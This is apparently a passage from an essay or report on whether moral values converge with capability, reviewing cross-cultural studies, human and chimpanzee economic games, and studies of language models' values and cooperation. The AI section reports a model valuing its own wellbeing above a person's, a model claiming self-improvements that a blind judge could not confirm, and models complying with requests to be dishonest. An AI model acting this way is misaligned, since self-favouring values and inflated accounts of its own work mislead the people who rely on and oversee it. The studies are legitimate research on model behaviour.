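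For convergence, the order matters less than what the religions require of people. Two large societies might both believe that heaven punishes sin but disagree about whether divorce is a sin. In the World Values Survey, countries with similar religions have more similar values even after adjusting for income and distance. Religions may therefore have helped make societies that share a faith more alike while preserving differences between societies of different faiths.

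### Virtues that every society praises

Some moral agreement seems nearly universal. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behaviour, and searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies. They found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours in 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and related subjects, and all but one of the judgements were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admired because it showed that the thief was not afraid.

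| Behaviour | Societies with a record of approval, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

"Considered good everywhere" here means that no society was recorded as condemning the behaviour in general. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Some gaps surely reflect what ethnographers happened to write down, since societies with longer records had evidence for more of the seven. The coding was also generous, because a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval. A later software search of the archive's texts for moral vocabulary again found most of the seven in most societies.

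Evidence is thinnest for fair division, the behaviour closest to what the ultimatum game measures. Curry and colleagues counted sharing as fair division only when people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. They found plenty of praise for sharing in general, but usually couldn't tell whether people meant sharing with kin, friends or everyone. The universalism survey found that people disagree on this same point.

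This agreement looks more like a common starting point than convergence, perhaps because people everywhere face similar problems in living together. The archive includes foraging bands as well as kingdoms and modern states. If people in all of them praise courage and help for relatives, then markets, courts and universities can't be the reason they agree.

Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society approved of something, not how strongly or what it ranked higher. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and that some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. The games and surveys suggest how much people can differ even when they approve of the same things. Chinese and Ethiopian respondents both favour their families, but by very different amounts. Students in Boston and Muscat both punish free riders,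 but those in Muscat often punish generous players too. The seven behaviours don't include personal freedom, as the philosopher David Wong noted in a published comment, yet national values have diverged most on personal freedom.

Judgments about life-and-death dilemmas are also partly shared across countries. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three stories in which one death would save several people. In every country, people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley towards one person than to push someone in front of it. But approval of each choice varied considerably between countries. It was lower where people find it hard to replace their friends and partners, perhaps because someone willing to sacrifice others seems a risky companion.

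Other critics doubted that cooperation covers all of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed to rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that people can share a virtue and still apply it in their own favour. They described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer.

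Wong's example comes from a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right, even against his father. Both men valued family and condemned theft, so a coder looking for the seven behaviours would record the same result for both.

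## Studies of intelligence and moral behaviour in humans and other animals

The cross-cultural games can't show how intelligence affects norms, because the societies differ in their markets and size, and there is no evidence that their members differ in intelligence. A written test wouldn't settle whether they do, since it would partly measure schooling. To isolate capability, researchers need people who live under the same institutions but differ in how well they reason. Years of schooling, a crude stand-in for reasoning, made little difference to offers within villages, but later studies have used proper tests of reasoning.

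An intelligent person might treat others well because she sees that cooperation will benefit her later, because she is good at working out what others consider right, or because she cares about them. A person can have one of these traits without the others. A skilled con artist, for example, knows what his victim considers fair but doesn't care about him.

### Repeated games with players sorted by test score

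Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test. Two days later, high scorers and low scorers played in separate sessions, without knowing how the researchers had sorted them. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner. When a match ended, each player got a new partner.

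High and low scorers cooperated about equally in the first five matches. Their cooperation rates then diverged, until high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and low scorers about 40 per cent.

Cheating in this game is usually a mistake, though a tempting one. Two players who always cooperate can each expect 48/(1 − 0.75) = 192 points from a match. A player who cheats in the first round, and whose partner then cheats in every later round, can expect 50 + 25 × 0.75/0.25 = 125. Low scorers were more likely to cheat right after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points and often ruined the rest of the match. Proto and colleagues compare this to a known lapse in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

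Two results count against the explanation that high scorers were simply nicer people. The groups did not differ, when asked afterwards, in how far they said they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The high scorers' advantage also appeared in only some of the games.

| Game | Immediate gain from betraying a cooperating partner | High scorers compared with low scorers |
|---|---|---|
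| Prisoner's dilemma, 75 per cent chance of another round | 2 points | 80 to 90 per cent cooperation, against about 40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 50 per cent chance of another round | 2 points | Little cooperation in either group, apart from one session of high scorers |
| Compromise game | 4 points | Compromised more often |
| Stag hunt | None | No clear difference |
| Turn-taking game | None | Began taking turns slightly sooner, then no clear difference |

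In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, and neither can gain by betraying the other. In the turn-taking game, one player gets 48 points and the other 25, so the fair solution is to alternate who gets 48. Once players were cooperating or taking turns, stopping brought no immediate reward, and low scorers kept going as well as high scorers did.

The second row of the table is the best evidence that high scorers weren't cooperating out of principle. They mostly cooperated when the gain from it was large and gave up when it was small. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium when matches are short, but trusting a stranger gains a player little. Suppose a partner is equally likely to cheat every time or to cooperate until cheated. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, a player who also cooperates until cheated can expect 66.5 points, and one who always cheats can expect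 62.5. With a 75 per cent chance, the figures are 139.5 and 112.5.

A later experiment in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups. Mixed groups cooperated more overall. Low scorers earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, while high scorers earned less. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) reports a close replication with a large sample. Intelligence again had no clear relation to whether people cooperated in the first round. More intelligent players were more likely to make their cooperation depend on their partner's and made fewer errors in carrying out their strategy.

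Intelligence can also make agreement harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players one another's intelligence test scores. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because high scorers trusted low-scoring partners less. In a version of the turn-taking game where the two payoffs were close together, high scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred.

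These experiments show a kind of convergence, since groups of high scorers in separate sessions ended up cooperating at similar rates. But the games made convergence easy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for the pair also gives both players the same amount, so nobody has to decide what division is fair. The bargaining models suggest that agents will disagree when many divisions are stable and each side prefers a different one, but most of these games don't create that situation.

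### Giving when nothing comes back

A player in a one-shot dictator game has nothing to gain later from being generous, so the game is a better test of whether intelligent people care more about others. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists nine earlier laboratory studies that used dictator games and similar tasks. More intelligent people gave less in four, gave more in three and were no different in two.

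Other experimenters have varied how much people can think before they give, for example by rushing them or making them hold a seven-digit number in memory. Across 60 such experiments with more than 12,000 people, the average effect on giving was −0.015 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. These experiments test momentary reflection rather than lasting ability, but they make it hard to believe that people are selfish on impulse and generous once they reason, or the reverse.

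The link is clearer outside the laboratory. Elinder and Erixson matched the test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men called up for military service at 18 or 19, with later records of their behaviour. A man who scored one standard deviation higher was 41 per cent more likely to give to charity, 30 per cent more likely to vote in a European election and 14 per cent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car.

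Intelligent men may also have had kinder or richer parents. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared twins within 5,890 pairs. The figures fell to 26 per cent for charity, 11 per cent for voting and 13 per cent for cars. For example, if 45 in every 100 men of average ability voted, the first estimate would imply that about 59 in every 100 men one standard deviation above average did, and the twin estimate would imply only 50. Income, education and family situation explained little of the remaining associations.

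This is the best evidence that intelligence itself leads people to do more for strangers, since the twins had the same parents and country. But twins can differ in other ways, and the registers count a man who gives a charity $20 as a donor while missing much of what people do for one another, such as spending every Sunday looking after a sick neighbour.

Swedish society also encourages all three kinds of behaviour. Intelligent men may care more about strangers, or they may be better at learning and following the norms of the country they live in. Under the first explanation, intelligent people should care more about strangers everywhere, whereas under the second, those in a society that prizes loyalty to the clan should be unusually loyal to their clans. The universalism survey gives some support to the second explanation. In rich Western countries, people with degrees favoured strangers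 more than their compatriots did, but in poorer countries they favoured them less.

A larger survey, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018), points the other way. It covered nearly 80,000 people in 76 countries and used their ratings of their own maths skill as a rough measure of cognitive ability. In almost every country, people who rated themselves higher were more altruistic and more trusting. They were also more willing to take revenge. Each extra point of self-rated maths skill went with 0.044 standard deviations more altruism and 0.040 more willingness to punish unfair treatment. Some of this may only reflect how people fill in surveys, since those who rate themselves highly at maths may rate themselves highly on everything.

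Even if the relationship is real, it implies that altruism shifts with capability, not that countries converge. Greater capability would narrow the gap between two countries only if it raised altruism more in the less altruistic one. None of these studies reports a direct test of whether the best reasoners from different countries resemble one another more than the worst reasoners do.

### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

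Chimpanzees differ from humans in capability much more than students differ from one another. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig. Two animals, a proposer and a responder, sat in neighbouring cages in front of two trays of raisins. The proposer pulled one tray halfway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way so that both could eat, or leave it, and neither got any.

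One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder, while the contents of the other varied. When the other tray held five for each, proposers still chose the 8–2 tray 75 per cent of the time, and responders refused only 5 per cent of those offers. People refuse an 8–2 split most often in this situation, when the proposer could have offered an even split. When the other tray held ten raisins for the proposer and none for the responder, proposers chose it almost half the time, and responders refused it 44 per cent of the time. Some of the acceptances were probably impulsive, because in separate trials the animals often pulled a rod even when it brought them no food.

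*Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion. A chimpanzee proposer chose between two tokens, one worth an equal split of six bananas and the other worth five for the proposer and one for the partner. The partner could then hand the chosen token to the experimenter for the food. Both chimpanzees and young children chose the equal token more often when they needed the partner's help than when they didn't.

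Proctor's and Jensen's teams disagree about which task the chimpanzees understood. According to *Do chimpanzees care about fairness?* (Yong, 2013), Proctor thought the sliding trays in Jensen's experiment might have been too complicated. Jensen replied that none of Proctor's responders ever refused an offer, however unequal, so there was no sign that proposers knew an offer could be refused. Only six chimpanzees took part in Proctor's experiment, and only two chose the equal token more often than chance would predict. Jensen's objection seems stronger, because fear of refusal can't explain fair offers if the proposers didn't know refusal was possible. But both experiments are weakened by requiring a chimpanzee to refuse by doing nothing while food was within reach.

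In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) sometimes gave the responder other food to choose instead of the proposer's offer. Responders then turned down unequal offers and proposers made fairer ones, though only nine apes took part. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) let two proposers compete for one responder, and their offers rose over the trials. Apes can evidently learn to offer more to a partner who has an alternative, without any norm of fairness. Researchers still dispute whether apes also dislike unfairness for its own sake. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* presents new evidence that bonobos do, but cites a recent meta-analysis of 18 species that found no such dislike.

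These results don't show that smarter creatures are fairer. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in language, in how readily they share food and in having norms at all. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted every offer they received, much as the chimpanzees did, but nobody would suggest that this was because they couldn't reason well enough to refuse.

### Predicting what another person will accept

Children start helping before they can reason much about other minds. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, report that 14-month-olds hand adults objects the adults can't reach, and that three-year-olds share rewards with other children. Jensen and colleagues argue that noticing a need isn't enough to make someone help. A passer-by can see that a homeless man needs money and keep walking, and a sadist understands his victim's feelings well.

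Better understanding of other minds seems to raise offers in the ultimatum game. Takagishi, Koizumi and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Cognitive and Emotional Perspective Taking in Economic Decision Making*, ran the game with 146 preschoolers. They also tested whether each child understood that another person can believe something false, such as that a toy is still in a box after someone has moved it. Children who were better at this offered more as proposers and refused less often as responders. Skill at recognising emotions made no difference. It seems likelier that these children offered more because they had a better idea of what the other child would accept than because they held a stronger norm of fairness, which should have made them refuse unfair offers more often.

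As children grow up, they also learn the norms of their own society, which can make children from different societies less alike. Bailey House and colleagues (2013) asked children in six societies to choose between keeping extra food and sharing equally with another child. Younger children made fairly similar choices everywhere. From middle childhood, each group's choices moved towards those of the adults around them, so the differences between societies grew. The older children could surely reason better than the younger ones, and evidently used some of that ability to learn how people in their own society behave.

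Studies of autistic people also test the role of prediction. In a study by Elisabeth Hill and David Sally, about a third of autistic participants offered nothing in the ultimatum game. The proposed explanation is that they had trouble predicting that the other player would refuse. This is consistent with Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, in which about 36 per cent of players gave nothing in dictator games, where the other player can't refuse. A proposer who doesn't expect a refusal is in effect playing a dictator game, so an offer of nothing isn't evidence that autistic people care less about others than anyone else does.

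The explanation is still uncertain. Most of the autistic participants offered something, and some of those who didn't may have taken the rules literally, since the rules permit an offer of zero. An experimenter could test this by asking each proposer which offers the other player would refuse. If those who offer nothing correctly expect a refusal, their offers have some other cause. Difficulty predicting refusals also doesn't imply low intelligence, because many autistic people reason very well about other things.

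### Whether ethicists behave better

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professors of ethics behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other departments. If skill at moral reasoning makes people behave better, the ethicists should have been among the best-behaved. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked the professors about matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records. They also sent emails that seemed to come from students, to see who replied.

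Schwitzgebel and Rust reported in 2014 that 60 per cent of ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of other professors, and these differences were too small to rule out chance.

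This is some evidence against the idea that better reasoning leads people to behave more alike, but the comparison has limits. All professors are trained to reason, so the study doesn't compare ethicists with people who reason badly. Some people may also take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, so studying it could have improved their behaviour without making it better than their colleagues'. And much of academic ethics concerns questions that rarely come up in daily life.

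A randomised experiment avoids the second problem. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned students to discuss an article on either the ethics of eating meat or charity. Among students who discussed meat, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the other group's share stayed at 52 per cent. So moral argument can change behaviour a little. Singer also makes a larger claim, that reasoning leads people towards the same standards. For that to be true, students who begin with different views would also have to end up closer together.

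### Three abilities and their effects on convergence

The experiments most clearly support the first ability, seeing the gains from cooperation. High scorers are better at sustaining profitable cooperation, and this should hold for any agents who need one another and will meet again. Seeing the gains gives such agents a reason to agree on something, but it also gives them reason to stop cooperating when the gains shrink, or to demand a larger share when they have more leverage.

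Skill at recognizing what others consider right probably works against global convergence as often as for it. A quick learner on Yasawa will pick up that an even split is proper, while one in an Au village will learn that a very large gift brings unwanted obligations. Each fits in better at home, but the villages remain as different as before. If the villages began to trade, the same skill would help each learner adapt to the other's customs, but only because the institutions around them had changed.

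The evidence on caring is the weakest. The Swedish twin data suggest that intelligence makes people somewhat more helpful to strangers, but the dictator game results don't agree, and the global survey links ability to revenge about as strongly as to kindness. Nearly all the people studied also began life with ordinary human sympathies, which appear in infants long before they can follow an argument. Reasoning may extend existing sympathy to more individuals, as Singer believes, but studies of humans can't show whether it would create sympathy in an agent that started with none.

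## Tests of values and cooperation in AI models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a little closer than people to agents that start without human sympathies, but they still pick up human values from their training text. A developer first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people and containing their moral opinions (pretraining). The developer then trains the model to give the kind of answers the company approves of (alignment training). Models come in many sizes, so researchers can compare weak ones with strong ones.

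If capability drives convergence, strong models should differ less from one another than weak ones do. This is fairly easy to check, but strong models might also agree because their developers trained them in similar ways, which is much harder to rule out.

### Choices between pairs of outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that stronger models have more similar values. The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, because a weak model may favour whichever comes first.

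They then gave each outcome a utility score with a mean μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best fitted the model's answers. The chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the parrot's mean is one unit higher than the alternative's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84 per cent of the time. When one set of scores predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

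Preferences were more coherent in models that did better on a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also compared pairs of models by treating each model's list of preference scores as a vector and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. As capability rose, the cosine rose and the scores of models with similar exam results became less spread out. This is convergence in the strict sense, because the models' scores became more alike rather than only shifting on average.

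The values that models converge on aren't obviously moral. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Singer and Huemer would hardly expect good reasoning to lead to these values. Mazeika's team suspects that the models agree because they learned from much the same text.

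Noise may also exaggerate the convergence. If any two models' true preferences correlate at 0.8, but noise makes up 60 per cent of the variation in each small model's scores, the scores of two small models will correlate at only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If noise makes up 10 per cent in large models, their scores will correlate at 0.72, even though the underlying agreement is the same. This is a serious possibility because weaker models did answer less consistently.

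Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute that coherence rises with scale. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For an endangered species, the versions might range from saving a few animals to restoring the whole population. Models then chose between each version and the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never pick a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one.

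On average, only 59.5 per cent of the series passed this test. The researchers tried 16 configurations of ten models, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time without reasoning and 59 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both cases, passing 54 and 74 per cent of the time.

Under this test, a single small dip fails a series, even when the general trend is upward, as it usually was. But a flat series passes, so a model that rejected every version of an outcome would count as coherent. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had the highest score (80 per cent with reasoning), and its curves were notably flat.

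Models can also have similar values without having coherent ones, since ten models could all make the same inconsistent choices. The results of Ajayi and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that larger models have more coherent values, but leave open whether their values are more alike.

Training may be important. The model GLM-4.5 passed 10 per cent of the time straight after pretraining and about 80 per cent after alignment training, without reasoning in either case. Part of this gap may be because the researchers scored the pretrained version differently.

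Models were least coherent about personal freedom, which is also where national values have diverged most in the World Values Survey. Reasoning raised the average pass rate on these questions only from 38 to 39 per cent, compared with a rise from 68 to 89 per cent on questions about life and species. Ajayi's team suggests that models reproduce the contradictions in what people write. If so, reasoning doesn't settle questions on which people still disagree.

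One-letter answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared models' quick decisions on everyday dilemmas with the order of arguments in their longer answers. The values reflected in the quick decisions correlated only weakly with those reflected in the longer answers. However, they tested five families of small models, and larger models may be more consistent.

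### Dilemmas and value surveys

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of these dilemmas to 75 model configurations, which ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Takemoto calculated how much each of nine features, such as being young or crossing legally, changed a character's chance of being spared. These nine numbers make up a moral profile, and Takemoto measured how far each model's profile was from the average human profile.

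The distance D fell as the number of parameters S rose, roughly according to

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to the human average, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Size explained about half of the variation in distance. Models with extended reasoning were also closer to the human average, especially among small models.

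Larger models seemed to vary less too, though Takemoto judged this by looking at the graph. The paper suggests that large models may be converging on a common moral profile that reflects the mix of opinions in their training data, or that they may only have become more consistent and predictable, without coming to share a single set of values.

Distance from the human average doesn't directly measure distance between models, but two models can't be farther apart than the sum of their distances from that average. As models approach the average, the largest possible difference between them therefore shrinks. This makes the study reasonable evidence for some convergence, at least on these nine features. However, an average over 233 countries and territories isn't the norm of any one society, and a model could learn it from text without discovering anything about right and wrong.

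Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions and scored its answers on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They concluded that advanced models share a narrow set of values outside the normal human range. Most models were farther from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

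In three families of models, later generations gave more tightly clustered answers. But the clustering is mostly among each model's own answers, which doesn't necessarily mean that different models agree more.

The figures that Zhang and colleagues give for individual models fit their conclusion less well. Twelve leading commercial models were between 0.54 and 1.51 away from the average person, while ten mostly smaller open models were between 0.41 and 1.15 away. Without the most extreme model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the commercial range shrinks to 0.54 to 1.14, only a little narrower than the open models' range. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two of the newest models in the table, gave the most scattered answers.

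Training choices strongly affected the models' profiles, which shifted between releases within the same family. Alignment training moved the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models towards the average human answer, but early versions of Meta's Llama in a different direction.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes an experiment that roughly imitates the reflection that matters most to defenders of the capability version. Six models from four companies each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. They could draft new instructions, test them in conversations, adopt them and repeat until they chose to stop. Each model did nine runs. Some runs had no assigned goal, and in others the model was asked to make itself happier or better.

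Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Helpfulness did too, except in GPT-4o, which included it in only four. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But the models also had distinct values. Claude Opus 4.5 stressed the limits of its knowledge, GPT-4o care, and xAI's Grok-4 playfulness.

All three shared values were already in the first version of the prompts that the models adopted, which is evidence against the idea that reflection brought the models together. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts matched its own initial answers better than those of any other model. This suggests that the values came from training, and that the rewriting mostly put them into words.

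Clarity and curiosity aren't much of a moral code, either, and the study measured only the prompts' content. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its instructions 101 times, often claiming great improvements. A blind judge compared its answers before and after 20 of the changes it made in such runs, and couldn't reliably tell which were better for any of the 20.

### Cooperation and giving in games

Models differ more clearly in games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including the ultimatum, dictator and common-pot games. The models differed little in how well they coordinated with a partner (the spread of scores was 6 per cent of the average) or worked out what an opponent would do (11 per cent). But cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent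 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the total, much as people do, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

The last round of a repeated game is a version of the test with the tourist and the shopkeeper, because cheating then has no later consequences. In a game that the players knew would last ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent typically for people. The first nine rounds alone would have made the two models look more alike than they were. Claude may have internalised a norm of cooperation, or it may just have failed to apply the reasoning about last rounds.

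de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar split among Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. In the last of 20 rounds, some of these models kept cooperating and others systematically cheated. Yet nearly all of them cooperated in a game where cooperating pays best whatever the other player does, which older models had often got wrong. Greater capability seems to have brought agreement where there is one best move, but not where the choice depends on how much the other player's earnings matter.

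A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning did. Across generations of small models, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent while Google's rose from 8 to 57 per cent. If capability set the level of cooperation, both rates should have moved in the same direction. The comparison between large and small models is flawed, though, because Affonso tested nine of the strongest models only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination, while the other models also played against each other. A model that returns cooperation will look less cooperative if its partners often cheat.

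In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models and found that reasoning at length could make models less generous. Four players contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally, so a player who puts in $100 gets back only $50 of it. The table shows averages over 100 trials.

| Models, without and with extended reasoning | Dictator gift, without → with | Contributed to the pot, without → with |
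|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 96% → 20% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same model | 41% → 32% | 99% → 93% |

Every model gave less with reasoning, but the models didn't become more alike. The average dictator gift fell from 47 to 33 per cent, while the gap between the most and least generous model grew from 9 to 14 points. Contributions to the pot were about as spread out as before, because Claude kept contributing after most of the others had stopped. Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment. In the third-party game, OpenAI's model punished less with reasoning (59 per cent, compared with 98 per cent without it), but DeepSeek's punished slightly more.

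Selfishness lowered earnings when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. At Warwick, by contrast, students with high reasoning scores cooperated more in repeated games. However, the models knew only that future interactions were uncertain, while the students knew the exact chance of another round.

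Some of the effect may also come from how the experimenters prompted the reasoning. In a separate test, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the decision into steps, and its contributions fell from 96 to 33 per cent with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one list ended with an instruction for the player to ensure its self-interest.

Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. In most of Li and Shirado's pairs, the two models may differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. Affonso's study includes a closer comparison, of two models each tested with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 or 40 per cent of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it.

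When people play a common-pot game, their contributions usually decline over the rounds. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same and one contributed less. A test of only the first round would have suggested that most of these models had converged on human behaviour.

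### A simulated band of foragers

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a prehistoric band to test which moral outlooks survive competition. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played every member of the band, and members could hunt, gather, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with two members of each of four types. Universal members helped everyone, reciprocal members helped those who helped back, kin-focused members helped only relatives, and selfish members helped nobody. Children inherited their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

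| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfishness did badly, but no outlook did best in every setting. Helping only relatives worked best when food was plentiful and failed completely when it was scarce. Two other language models gave the same result for plentiful food. This fits the institutional version of the convergence claim better than the capability version, because the same model played every character and only the circumstances changed. With only four runs per setting, though, the difference between two survivals and three is not meaningful.

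The simulation also can't show which values a model would adopt, because Zhou and colleagues assigned each character a fixed type. Selfish members often attacked one another. The researchers say this emerged from the characters' reasoning, but it may instead reflect how selfish people behave in the stories the model learned from.

### Honesty and the reach of training

A model can name honesty as a value and still help someone cheat. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with requests to be dishonest 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for people.

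It is also hard to predict how broadly training will affect a model's behavior. Affonso cites work by Betley and colleagues in which training models on a narrow task made them misbehave in unrelated areas. But in the small models that Nair and Wang tested, alignment training only modestly improved the match between the values shown in quick decisions and those shown in longer answers. If several companies train their models on similar moral tests, the models could come to give similar answers on those tests but still behave differently elsewhere.

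### Other reasons models might agree

Shared training text is the most obvious alternative explanation for why values converge as models become more capable. Most developers train on large parts of the same internet, and larger models learn more of it. Two students who memorise the same textbook will give more similar answers the harder they study, even if the textbook is wrong. Mazeika's and Takemoto's results both fit this explanation.

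Many models have also learned from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to copy the answers of a larger one that is more expensive to run. If five models have all learned from a sixth, agreement among the six amounts to counting one model's answers six times. Distillation also makes it harder to compare models by size. Ajayi and colleagues suspect it may make a small model's preferences more coherent than those of the model it copied, which could be why GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4.

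Alignment training pushes in the same direction, since most companies want an assistant that is helpful, polite and unlikely to cause a scandal. The largest models mostly come from a few companies that can afford a lot of this training, so size and alignment tend to increase together. Takemoto used statistical controls for model family, but these remove only part of the problem.

A model can also appear to have better values because it is better at predicting what people approve of. A strong model is more likely to recognise a dilemma as a moral test and identify the answer most people would endorse. Stated values would then converge even if behaviour didn't. The studies so far mostly show this pattern, with models stating fairly similar values but differing widely in how much they cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because no study put the same models through all of these tests.

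### Separating capability from training

Researchers could separate the two causes by preparing two collections of text with the same science, mathematics and practical knowledge but different moral customs. In one, people would split windfalls equally. In the other, the finder would keep most of the money, and people would see a large gift as a burden, as the Au do. The researchers would then train models of several sizes from scratch on each collection. They would not train any model on another's answers, and they would give every model the same brief training in following instructions, with no moral content.

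Tests of mathematics and planning would confirm that the larger models were more capable. Every model would then play dictator games and repeated games with a known last round, and answer dilemmas both briefly and at length. Asking each question many times would show how much of the difference between models was noise.

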